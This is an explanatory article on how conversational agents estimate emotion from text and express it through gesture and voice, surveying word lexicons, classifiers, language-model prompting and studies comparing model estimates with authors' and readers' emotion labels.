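# How conversational agents infer emotion from text and show emotion in gesture and voice

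## What does it mean for an agent to read emotion from text and show emotion in return?

A conversational agent is a computer program that holds a dialogue with a person, in typed text or in speech. It may have no body, like a chatbot, or speak through a robot or an avatar (an animated figure on a screen). Some agents estimate how a person feels from the words the person types or says. They then use this estimate to adjust, for example, a robot's gestures or the speed and pitch of a synthetic voice. Researchers place this work in affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. "Affect" is psychologists' general word for feelings and moods.

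### From words to display in four steps

Software first estimates a person's emotion from their words. The next step is to decide what to do with the estimate, if anything. Finally, the agent moves or speaks in a way that people will recognise as emotional.

In a hypothetical case, a woman types to her pharmacy's online assistant, an avatar with a synthetic voice: "Great, my pills are late again. I guess I'll just go without." The software labels the message "anger" with a probability of 0.7. The designers have paired anger with calm concern, so the avatar draws its brows together slightly, slows its speech and tells her it will trace the parcel.

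An agent can fail at every step. The text may leave out something important, as when a customer asking about a delivery of heart pills doesn't mention that she took her last one this morning. Even when the text contains enough information, the agent can misread it. If she writes "great" sarcastically, a crude program that counts happy words would classify her as pleased. An agent that estimates the emotion correctly can still choose a poor response, such as answering anger sharply or offering three sentences of sympathy to someone who wanted a delivery date. Finally, the agent can choose a sensible response but express it badly. In *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard (1997), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a pioneer of the field, observes that a person who is terribly upset with you is unlikely to feel understood if you gleefully reply "I understand!"

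Several of these failures can happen in a row. *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers* (Picard, 2005) describes a character that bursts in on a busy person, gives useless advice and does not notice the person's annoyance. The person shows more annoyance, and the character ignores it. When the person orders it to leave, it winks and dances, which is a fault in how it displays emotion. Picard labelled not noticing the annoyance a failure to recognise emotion, and ignoring it a failure to respond to emotion appropriately.

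Distinguishing the steps is useful because a fitting response is weak evidence that the agent estimated the emotion correctly. An agent that made no estimate and responded to every message with mild concern would have done just as well with the woman and her pills.

People most easily forget the step of deciding whether and how to respond. Doing nothing is often a reasonable choice. Picard's *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999) allowed that some machines are useful as rigid tools and can stay that way, and her *Toward Machines with Emotional Intelligence* counted knowing when not to show emotion as part of emotional intelligence. Recognizing an emotion also doesn't determine the right response. In her 1997 book, Picard imagined a computer piano tutor that slows down and encourages a pupil who is frustrated and making mistakes. She added that the tutor should not always try to make the pupil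 happy, and that it should not make the lesson easier every time the pupil is upset.

### Felt, perceived, inferred and displayed emotion

Now add one more fact about the woman. She is not especially angry. She is frightened.

Her fear is the *felt emotion*, the one the writer or speaker has. Other people know about it mainly because she tells them. If ten strangers read her message, most would probably say she sounds angry. That anger is the *perceived emotion*, the one readers or listeners think she feels. The software's "anger, 0.7" is the *inferred emotion*. The avatar's calm concern is the *displayed emotion*, the one the agent appears to show, whether or not any feeling lies behind it.

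The system matched the emotion readers perceived but missed the one the writer felt. This can easily happen because readers, not writers, label the text in many emotion datasets. A system with access to the writer's prescription record might have inferred fear, but a panel of strangers who saw only the message would have marked that answer wrong. An accuracy figure means little unless we know whether the testers compared the system with the writers or with the readers.

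Picard drew a similar line in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report with the same title as her later book. She separated a person's emotional state from the emotional experience, which is the part of the state the person consciously perceives, and from the emotional expression, which is whatever the person reveals, on purpose or not. Nobody else can observe the state directly. She asked readers to treat the phrase "recognizing emotions", when applied to computers, as shorthand for measuring outward behaviour that very probably goes with an emotion. She did not think asking people settles the matter either, because she expected their reports to vary a great deal.

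People can also perceive emotion that nobody meant to express. Picard noted that most email users find that recipients read emotion into a message regardless of what the sender intended. People do the same with machines. When a wind-up toy dog wags its tail, an intelligent adult may remark that the dog likes them. This matters for the last step of the chain because designers do not control what the onlooker sees, so the woman may see boredom where the pharmacy's designers meant calm concern.

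Picard proposed that a computer that reads a person's emotions should also show the person what it has read. She called this affective symmetry. It is a partial remedy for wrong estimates, because the person can then correct them. The idea is sensible, but it only helps people who know what they feel and are willing to say so.

### Three ways to describe an emotion

The software in the example returned a named category. Most people talk about emotions this way, and a well-known theory supports it. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, the psychologist Ekman (1992) drew largely on research into faces to argue that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise are separate states that evolved because each helps with some recurring task in life. Each emotion is a family of related states. Ekman and a colleague had described more than 60 facial expressions of anger, all of which share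 lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips.

Ekman acknowledged that the evidence was uneven and called the article more of a research agenda than a theory. He thought there was robust evidence of a distinctive, universal facial expression for five of the six emotions. The evidence for surprise was weaker because people in one of the two preliterate cultures he had studied did not reliably distinguish surprised faces from frightened ones. He expected vocal expressions to be universal too, but said nobody had yet gathered the evidence across Western and non-Western cultures. He also warned that everyday emotion words do not necessarily match his emotion families. A designer who sorts typed messages into Ekman's six categories is therefore using a scheme based on faces, and needs separate evidence that it suits text.

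Robert Plutchik, a professor of psychiatry, proposed eight primary emotions: joy, acceptance, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. According to The New York Sun's *Robert Plutchik, Definer of Animal Emotions*, he arranged them in a circle, like a colour wheel, and combined them into secondary emotions such as love. In her 1995 report, Picard found proposals ranging from two to twenty basic emotions. She thought computer scientists didn't have to wait for theorists to agree, because a short list makes the engineering easier whether or not its emotions are truly basic.

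One can also place an emotion on scales instead of in a category. The usual scales are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, the psychologist Russell (1980) proposed that emotion words fall in a circle around these two axes. Pleasure sits at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90 and distress at 135, followed by displeasure, depression, sleepiness and relaxation. Russell asked 36 students to arrange eight emotion words in a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the median correlation between the students' arrangements and his was 0.80.

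The students also sorted 28 further words under the eight headings and often disagreed. For "happy", 21 chose pleasure and 8 chose excitement. Russell concluded that emotion words lack sharp boundaries. So if a system spreads its probability over "annoyed", "angry" and "frustrated", the model may be poor, or the words may overlap.

Scales can fail to separate emotions that call for different replies. "Angry" and "afraid" sit close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and agitated, so a system that records only valence and arousal can hardly tell whether the woman at the pharmacy is furious or terrified. Ekman's findings on faces led him to abandon his earlier belief that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to capture the differences among emotions.

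Anger differs from fear largely in how the person views the situation. Psychologists call this view an appraisal, a judgement of what an event means for one's goals, such as who caused it and whether one can change it. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) summarised Klaus Scherer's version, in which people assess how novel an event is, whether it is pleasant in itself, how it affects their goals and needs, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their norms and their view of themselves. Ekman cited a simpler scheme by Nancy Stein and Tom Trabasso, in which people feel anger when somebody has caused the loss of a goal, sadness when they have failed to reach or keep a goal, and fear when they expect to fail.

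The woman fits two of these descriptions, because the pharmacy has let her down and she expects to come to harm. The appraisal also suggests what would help, since an emergency supply would deal with the fear and an apology would not. But a system can work out an appraisal only if it knows something about her goals and circumstances, and she typed very little about either. The three approaches are compatible, and Ekman himself thought that appraisals probably differ from one basic emotion to the next.

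### Why use words at all?

Words alone give limited evidence about feelings. Picard pointed out in 1995 that a telephone call conveys much more than an email because the voice adds emotion to the words. Most email users have seen a reader mistake a message's tone, and writers invented smileys to make up for this.

In a text chat, an agent usually has only the words from which to infer emotion. Picard suggested that keyboards might register typing rhythm and pressure, but an ordinary chat service receives the characters and little more. Many voice systems are similarly limited because they first convert speech into a transcript, and the part of the program that composes the reply receives only that transcript. This leaves out prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech. Native audio models avoid this loss because they take in and produce sound directly.

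Another reason to read emotion from text is that some people's faces or voices do not show what they feel. Ekman studied people with Möbius syndrome, a facial paralysis present from birth, who reported great difficulty forming and keeping even casual relationships. He also cited research on stroke patients who can no longer produce the prosody of emotional speech. A system that judged such people by face or tone would misread them badly, and their words may be a better guide. A robot project for people with Parkinson's disease addressed the same problem.

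### Where the field came from

In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), Picard recalled that when she took up the subject of emotion, nobody serious wanted anything to do with the word. She had been trying to build computers that could see and hear as people do, and realised that emotion influences what people see and hear. Her 1995 report set out the programme, and her 1997 book defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The report sorted computers by whether they could perceive emotion and whether they could express it. Most could do neither. The Macintosh of the day could express a little emotion, by showing a smiling disk when the user inserted one, but could not perceive any. A computer tutor that noticed frustration would be able to perceive emotion. Picard thought a machine with both abilities would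 communicate best with people. She looked for evidence of emotion mainly in faces, voices and bodily signals such as skin conductance, but noted that people also perceive it in text.

The embodied conversational agents that followed gave the computer a body to converse with. *Embodiment in Conversational Interfaces* (Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues, 1999) presented Rea, a life-like estate agent on a large projection screen who showed houses to visitors while cameras tracked their heads and hands. Rea nodded, gestured and shifted her gaze to manage the conversation, not to express emotion. A nod told the visitor that Rea was following, and raised eyebrows with lowered hands gave the visitor the turn to speak (Cassell, *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*). Other researchers worked on emotion itself. In *Tears and Fears*, Gratch and Marsella set out to build virtual characters whose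 behaviour suggests an underlying emotion. Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with movable ears, eyebrows and lips, which picked up a speaker's emotional intent from tone of voice, without using the meaning of the words, and answered with its face, its posture and a kind of babble.

None of these machines had to feel anything to work. Picard doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but she was willing to bet that they would one day feign them better than people do. Breazeal put "emotion" in quotation marks whenever she meant Kismet's analogue of human or animal emotion. The pharmacy's avatar can likewise look concerned without feeling concern, and whether a machine could ever feel it is a separate question.

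## How does a system get from words to an emotion?

The pharmacy's software took in two sentences and returned "anger" with a probability of 0.7. Software can produce such a result in several ways. The oldest programs count emotional words. Many recent ones pass the text to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to continue a given text.

A made-up complaint shows how the methods differ. A customer writes to a bakery's chatbot, "Thanks so much. The cake arrived a day after my daughter's party." She is angry and being sarcastic, but her message contains "thanks" and "party" and no angry words.

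### Counting words

The simplest programs look up each word in a list. LIWC, a text-analysis program, compares every word of a text with its dictionaries and reports the percentage of words in each category. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion.

The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council Canada, covers more specific emotions. Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) puts its size at about 14,000 words. Each word has ten yes-or-no scores, one for each of eight emotions, one for positive and one for negative. The scores came from members of the public, and Mohammad and Turney's *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) thanks more than 2,000 of them. Before rating a word, they had to choose a word of similar meaning from a short list, which steered them towards one sense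 of it. The researchers later merged the senses, so a word's scores include the emotions of all its senses, whichever one a sentence uses.

A lexicon entry records an emotion that people associate with a word. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2020) gives the example of "party", which people associate with joy although the word does not mean joy. This association is enough to mislead a program reading the bakery complaint, which scores 8.3% for joy because 1 of its 12 words is "party".

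Mohammad advises users of emotion word lists not to draw conclusions about a single sentence from the emotions associated with its words. He thinks the lists work better on large amounts of text and for comparisons, such as whether people used more anger words this year than last. A chatbot that uses a list to score one message at a time goes against this advice. Word lists do have the advantage that anyone can see which word produced a score and delete a bad entry.

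### Adding facts about everyday life

Some sentences are plainly emotional but contain no emotion words. *A Model of Textual Affect Sensing using Real-World Knowledge* (Liu, Lieberman and Selker, 2003) gives the example of a woman who writes that her husband has filed for divorce and wants custody of the children. A program that looks for emotion words would find none in her example, and it would also be likely to misread "today wasn't a happy day at all".

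Liu and his colleagues at MIT tried to give their program common sense by using Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of about 400,000 everyday facts in simple English sentences, roughly a tenth of which related to emotion. The program first gave known emotion words scores for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. It then passed part of each score on to other things mentioned in the same fact. For example, "exciting" starts with 1 for happiness and 1 for surprise. Since rollercoasters are exciting, "rollercoaster" gets 0.5 for each, and since amusement parks have rollercoasters, "amusement park" gets 0.25.

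The program labeled a new sentence by combining the results of four models. The most precise one matched whole events, such as a person getting into a car accident, which scored 1 for fear. Another looked up single concepts, and a third looked up verbs and modifiers. The last classified things only as good or bad and applied handwritten rules to them. Under one rule, a sentence is negative when the narrator does something bad to something good, as in "I wrecked my car".

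That rule would handle "I dropped the cake" but not the bakery complaint, in which a cake merely arrives. Unless the collection included a fact about late cakes, the program would probably connect the cake with parties and infer happiness, much as the word list does.

The researchers tested the program inside an email application called EmpathyBuddy, where a cartoon face changed expression as the user typed. Twenty people tried it and two other versions, one whose face never changed and one whose face changed at random. They rated EmpathyBuddy the most intelligent of the three, though they found the random faces slightly more entertaining. These ratings are encouraging for the application but are weak evidence that the labels were right, because the researchers left the comparison with human labels for later work.

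### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that learns to assign labels from examples that people have labelled, so what it learns depends on who those people were and what they were asked.

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, assembled one of the largest collections, 58,009 English comments from Reddit. They removed the most offensive material and kept comments of 3 to 30 words or punctuation marks. They also used a preliminary model to remove some comments expressing the most common emotions, although admiration was still 30 times as frequent as grief. Three raters read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no emotion label in common. The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. They could give a comment several labels, chosen from 27 emotions and neutral, but 83% of comments received only one.

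The GoEmotions instructions asked raters to identify the emotions that the writer of each Reddit comment had expressed. But the raters saw only the comment, and nobody asked the writers what they had felt. The labels are therefore third-party judgments, and a classifier that reproduces them perfectly has learned to predict perceived emotion.

Demszky and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text, by training it further on these comments. They discarded labels that only one rater had chosen, trained on 80% of the remaining comments, and divided the rest equally between tuning the training settings and a final test. During training, the model predicts the labels for a comment, compares them with the raters' choices, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error.

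The finished classifier takes in a comment and computes a raw score *z* for each of the 28 labels. It turns each score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each label is a separate yes-or-no question, so the 28 probabilities need not add up to 1. A comment can score 0.8 for both annoyance and disappointment. Other classifiers use the softmax function, which divides e^*z* for each label by the sum of e^*z* over all the labels. The probabilities then always add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. A designer who reads "anger, 0.7" needs to know which function produced it, because softmax leaves only 0.3 for all the other emotions together, while sigmoid leaves them unconstrained.

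The bakery complaint is hard for such a classifier to label. In GoEmotions, "thanks" is the word most closely tied to gratitude, and "cake" is one of the five words most typical of excitement, probably because Reddit users wish one another a happy "cake day" on the anniversary of joining. But BERT takes the whole sentence into account, and "a day after" makes a cheerful reading less likely. The scores might be 0.5 for gratitude, 0.4 for annoyance and 0.3 for disappointment. If the designer counts only scores above 0.45, the chatbot will treat the customer as grateful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would add annoyance and disappointment.

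The cake example also shows why a classifier may need more training before it is used in a new setting. *Emo Pillars* (2025), which fine-tuned newer classifiers on the same comments, describes this as adapting them to Reddit's topics and writing style. A bakery could similarly fine-tune a classifier on its own complaints. Demszky and colleagues tested this approach on nine other datasets and describe three in detail, including one of tweets and one of personal accounts of emotional events. With only 100 or 200 labelled examples from one of these three, a model first trained on GoEmotions did significantly better than one trained on the new examples alone. The advantage disappeared when most of the new dataset was available for training. The other six datasets showed similar trends.

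### Ratings instead of labels

Some datasets record how strong or how pleasant an emotion is, not only which emotion it is. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) contains ratings for 10,062 English sentences from news, blogs, essays, fiction, letters and travel guides. Raters used five-point scales for valence, arousal and dominance, with cartoon figures illustrating the points. Dominance, the degree of control a person seems to have over the situation, can help separate anger from fear, which tend to be hard to tell apart by valence and arousal alone.

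EmoBank has two sets of ratings for each sentence. Five people judged what the writer felt, and in a separate task five judged what the sentence would make an average reader feel. The ratings can differ a great deal. For example, a journalist may report without emotion that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final, and French readers will still be unhappy.

An agent needs the writer ratings to infer what the customer feels. The bakery complaint might well amuse a stranger, and a system trained on reader ratings would then score it as pleasant. Even the writer ratings measure perceived emotion, since the raters were guessing the feelings of someone they had never met.

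A program can convert such ratings into named emotions, but it does so more accurately for some emotions than for others. Buechel and Hahn trained a program to predict older scores for Ekman's six emotions from their own ratings of the same 1,192 news headlines. With both sets of their ratings as input, the correlation was 0.78 for joy and only 0.17 for surprise. Human raters had also agreed least about surprise, so the low correlation may not be due entirely to the three scales.

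*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) combines named emotions with a measure of their strength. It contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, many of which had few such resources. Fluent speakers rated joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), though the English set leaves out disgust. The researchers say they wanted to record what most people think the speaker might have felt, and they do not claim to have recorded the speaker's true emotion.

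An emotion counted as present if at least two raters gave it 1 or more and the average rating was above 0.5. Suppose five people rate a message for anger. If three give it 1 and two give it 0, the average is 0.6 and the message is labeled angry. If only two give it 1, the average is 0.4 and the message is not labeled angry, even though two raters noticed anger.

Muhammad and colleagues also published the individual ratings, as did Demszky and colleagues. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows that the individual BRIGHTER ratings let researchers tell whether readers disagreed about the presence of anger or only about its strength, information that is lost in the merged label.

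### Asking a language model

A large language model can label a message without any training on an emotion dataset. The designer writes an instruction, called a prompt, and adds the message. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the model the 28 GoEmotions labels and told it to return only a list of all that applied. For EmoBank, they asked for three numbers between 1 and 5.

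Muhammad and colleagues gave their models eight worked examples and asked them to reason step by step before answering. The wording of the prompt affected performance. Across three paraphrases of the same English prompt, one older model, Dolly, scored between about 37 and 45 out of 100. The models also tended to do better with instructions in English, even when the text was in another language. A designer who changes a prompt should therefore test the system again.

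A good language model would probably detect the sarcasm in the bakery complaint and output "annoyance, disappointment", because its training data includes many messages in which people thank a company for a failure. But the labels alone don't show what the model identified as the cause of the customer's annoyance.

The designer can ask about that directly by basing the prompt on appraisal. The questions might be what the customer wanted, whether the event helped or blocked it, who caused the event, and whether anyone can still put it right. For the bakery complaint, sensible answers would be that she wanted a cake at the party, the late delivery prevented this, the bakery or its courier was responsible, and nobody can now get the cake there on time. A blocked goal with somebody to blame suggests anger, and an irreversible loss suggests sadness. Her thanks don't fit these facts, which is a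 reason to read them as sarcastic.

This method is the most informative for an agent that has to choose a reply, because it separates the part of the problem the bakery can address, for example with a refund, from the part it cannot. It also makes the model more likely to invent details. The customer never said that she wanted the cake for the party itself; the model added that from its general knowledge of cakes and parties. Different people can also appraise the same event differently. Coherent answers don't prove that the model used the questions to reach its label, since it may have produced the label "anger" first and then generated reasons to match.

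### Getting a probability from a language model

A list of labels contains no probabilities, so Inoshita and colleagues asked each model the same question 40 times and counted how often each label appeared. If 30 of the 40 answers to the bakery complaint included annoyance and 20 included disappointment, the shares would be 0.75 and 0.5. These add up to more than 1 because one answer can name both emotions. Dividing each share by their total gives 0.6 and 0.4, which can be compared with the spread of choices among human raters.

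The answers vary because the model picks each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and Inoshita and colleagues took ten answers at each of four temperatures, from 0 to 1. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, so its ten answers will usually be identical. At higher temperatures the answers vary more. The probability therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the distance between its distribution and the human one fell from 0.55 at temperature 0 to 0.45 at temperature 1, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

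An estimate from 40 answers is also rough. Even if all 40 were independent and came from the same temperature, a share of 0.75 would have a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or about 0.07. The answers cost little, since the researchers paid about $400 for 640,000, or about 2.5 cents for 40. In a live conversation, though, a designer may prefer not to run the model 40 times before the agent replies.

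A fine-tuned classifier needs only one run and gives the same numbers for the same message every time. It learned to produce those numbers from the choices of human raters, whereas the language model's 0.75 means that the model gave a certain answer in three-quarters of its runs. Inoshita and colleagues caution that this variation is not the same as disagreement among people, who may differ in culture or in how they see the situation. The 0.75 also does not mean that the customer has a 75% chance of feeling annoyed. A designer could instead ask the model to write down a probability, but that number would be generated text and would need checking like any other output.

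Inoshita and colleagues also point out that sampling only approximates a model's uncertainty and does not measure its internal representations. Researchers can study those more directly with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a message. The researcher records the activations for many messages labeled by emotion, trains the probe to predict the labels from them, and tests it on new messages. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about emotion. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change as expected.

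When a customer calmly reports that her daughter was in tears, a probe for sadness could pick up the daughter's emotion instead of the customer's. To show that a model represents the *user's* emotion, an experiment needs messages in which the user's emotion differs from that of the people they mention.

### Following a conversation

Suppose the bakery's customer had written a day earlier: "Could you bring the cake on Sunday instead? We're saving it for when her grandmother visits." The customer's thanks would then be sincere, because the cake came a day after the party at her request, and every inference of anger would be wrong.

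Without such context, readers can reasonably attach more emotions to the same words. *Emo Pillars* cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues that found this in the GoEmotions comments. Demszky and colleagues suspected that grief and nervousness, which few specific words signal, need more context than a single comment provides. Researchers studying emotion recognition in conversation therefore use the preceding turns when labeling each turn.

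In 2003, Liu and colleagues described a simple program that used neighboring sentences to adjust the emotions it assigned to sentences in a story by a single writer. If a surprised sentence came before a neutral one, the program changed the neutral one to 50% surprised, on the grounds that surprise does not vanish instantly. It changed a neutral sentence between two angry ones to 75% angry. It also labeled fear followed by happiness as relief, and repeated mild anger as frustration. A live agent could use most of these rules, but it could not apply the rule for a neutral message between two angry ones until the second angry message arrived.

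A dialogue adds a second speaker, and a program that doesn't separate the two may attribute the chatbot's cheerfulness to the customer. DialogueRNN, a neural network from 2019, keeps a separate set of numbers for each speaker. It updates the speaker's numbers with each new turn and uses them to label the turn's emotion. With a large language model, the designer usually puts the whole conversation into the prompt and marks who said what. The model can then connect a customer's "fine, whatever" with the three failed deliveries mentioned earlier.

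Carrying emotion forward can also cause errors. A customer who was furious on Monday may be content once the refund arrives, but a system that gives too much weight to her earlier messages will still treat her as angry. The system should use earlier turns to help interpret the new one, while allowing for the possibility that her emotion has changed.

Earlier turns cannot make up for the prosody that a transcript leaves out. If the bakery's customer telephones, gives a long sigh and says a flat "thanks so much", the language model may receive the same three words that a delighted customer would say. The transcription software may also add its own punctuation, whereas a typed message keeps the capitals, exclamation marks and emojis that the writer chose.

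## How often is the estimate right?

The pharmacy's software matched the emotion readers perceived in the woman's message, but not the emotion she felt. Researchers have compared models' estimates both with what writers felt and with what readers perceived, and the results differ.

### Agreement with the author

A *first-party label* is an emotion label given by a text's author. A *third-party label* comes from another person or a model that reads the text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They asked 123 social media users in the United States for screenshots of their own posts from the past year, and received 729 valid ones. For each post, the author ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of the 27 GoEmotions emotions and neutral. Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's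 age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's own labels.

They scored the votes by F1, which combines two measures. Suppose a system labels ten posts as angry, and the authors of four of them agree. Its precision is 4/10, or 0.4. If eight authors in all called their posts angry, the system found four of the eight, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

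F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as a common one. It is not the percentage of correct answers.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
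| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models beat both groups of readers, but only because they found more of the emotions that authors had ticked. The models' precision was no better than that of readers who resembled the author. When the models named an emotion, the author had ticked it only 38% of the time, averaged across emotions.

Majority voting may also have favoured the models. With 28 options, two readers who sense much the same emotion can easily choose different labels, and a label counted only if a majority chose it. The models generally agreed with one another more than the readers did, so they probably lost fewer labels this way.

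Models and readers both did well when the author used plain words, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. They did badly on posts like one that introduced a pet dove called Toki. Its author ticked love, excitement and optimism, but the text contained little more than the bird's name, its species and a smiley. Replies from Reddit threads were also hard, probably because the models and readers couldn't see the rest of the thread. Many authors also ticked neutral for posts that contained emotional language.

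The score of 0.40 is an imperfect measure of how well models infer feelings from text. Li and colleagues asked each author what the post expressed, which may differ from what the author felt. Some authors' labels looked careless, but the researchers kept them because no outsider could check them. More than half of the posts included images, which the readers and the models also saw. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may do better, although no model can infer a feeling that the post gives no sign of.

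Researchers can also test models on emotions that people have named themselves. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the writer named an emotion with a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am". They blanked out the emotion word and asked 14 models to fill it in. GPT-4o supplied the writer's exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers.

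This is a strict test, since "grateful" counts as wrong if the writer put "thankful". Shu and colleagues also compared the words by their entries in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, where "angry" and "furious" have the same scores. GPT-4o still matched the writer only 39% of the time, or 44% with the similar posts. Many of the remaining errors were matters of degree. Models often wrote "afraid" where the person had written "terrified", an error that could lead an assistant to underestimate an emergency. They also used "anxious" and "frustrated" for many states that people described as restless, panicked, irritated or disheartened.

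Giving GPT-4o more text did not improve its estimates. On a sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers gave it the complete post instead of an extract, which added about 1,000 words on average, and its exact matches went from 34.8% to 34.6%. Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

The researchers then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer had clearly disagreed, and showed both words to three experts on emotion without telling them which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, judged the two equally good for 5, and reached no majority on the other 22. So experts who checked an agent's estimates against its transcripts would approve many that the customers would reject, and these errors would be hard to catch without asking the customers.

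Fewer studies have tested newer models against people's own reports. In *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, Džubur and Pejović tested GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025. For two weeks, 12 people rated their valence and arousal on their phones several times a day, giving 787 reports. The model received the text shown on the screen in the five minutes before a report. The researchers tried two prompts and compared the model's estimates with a rule that always predicted the person's average. Among the ten people with enough data to test, the rule did at least as well as both prompts for seven on valence and eight on arousal.

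That result is discouraging, but it applies only loosely to a chatbot. Most of the text came from apps such as Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, and other people presumably wrote much of it. The study's software also skipped messaging apps by default. The simple rule is still a useful comparison for any agent that talks to the same person repeatedly, because an estimate adds nothing if it is no more accurate than the person's average.

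### When the words reveal more

Models do much better on some material. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The models judged both positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, some of whom read the same transcripts while others watched the videos.

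This does not contradict Li and colleagues, who also found that models did better than human readers. Matching people at a task is not a great achievement when people do it badly. The material differed, too. A person who tells an emotional story usually explains what happened and why it mattered, whereas someone who writes a short post may explain neither. Li and colleagues also required a choice among 28 labels, many of them close in meaning.

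*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) offers some evidence that accuracy depends on the material. The researchers trained text models on listeners' ratings of podcasts, then used them to estimate valence and arousal in 273 recorded monologues, about two minutes long on average. The speakers had rated their own valence and arousal just after talking, and other people had rated short segments of the recordings. The researchers compared the models' estimates with both sets of ratings.

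Their measure was the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means, then

CCC = 2*r*σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set of ratings is always too high or too close to the middle of the scale.

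For valence, the text models' agreement with the observers' ratings was 0.62 and 0.64, but their agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only about 0.31. For arousal, their agreement with the speakers was close to zero. The human observers also agreed poorly with the speakers. Averaged over each monologue, the CCC between their ratings and the speakers' was 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. A model trained on observers' ratings is unlikely to predict the speakers' ratings better than the observers do.

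Valence estimates matched speakers' own ratings much more closely when the speaker was talking about something personally important. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, estimate the valence of each monologue and score its personal significance from 1 to 5. The CCC between the valence estimates and the speakers' ratings was 0.8 in the highest significance group, 0.49 in the next, and near zero in the two lowest. The result is promising, but the same model produced both scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance scores by hand for obvious errors.

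Agents cannot always be trusted when the subject matters to the person, because the significance scores came from the words. The pharmacy customer's pills matter enormously to her, but her 12 words do not show how much is at stake.

### Agreement with readers

Most emotion datasets contain only readers' labels, so most accuracy figures describe agreement with readers. These figures can also be high just because one label is very common. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, 83% of lines are labeled neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 83% of the time.

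Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) show in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* that an average can hide poor recognition of particular emotions. On DailyDialog, Qwen-32B had an F1 of 0.77 when common emotions counted for more, but 0.41 when all emotions counted equally (macro F1). Its F1 was 0.83 for neutral and 0.13 for fear. A pharmacy that chose this model for its score of 0.77 would find it nearly useless for recognising frightened customers. All four models tested on DailyDialog made many of their errors on lines with a negation or an exclamation mark, and got about half of those lines wrong.

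Some of these errors may only reflect disagreement among people about the correct label. Ben Khalifa and colleagues took 200 lines from each of four collections of dialogue, two of them based on the sitcom *Friends*, and had four people label each line again. Counting the original label, at least four of the five labels agreed for only 35% of the lines, and most of those lines were neutral. The average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across the collections.

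The researchers then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the five opinions. Accuracy rose to between 0.70 and 0.97, depending on the model and the collection. This standard is too generous, because when five people name three of the seven possible emotions, a random guess will match one of them 43% of the time. Scoring the same lines against a single official label is too strict, so the models' true ability probably lies between the two scores.

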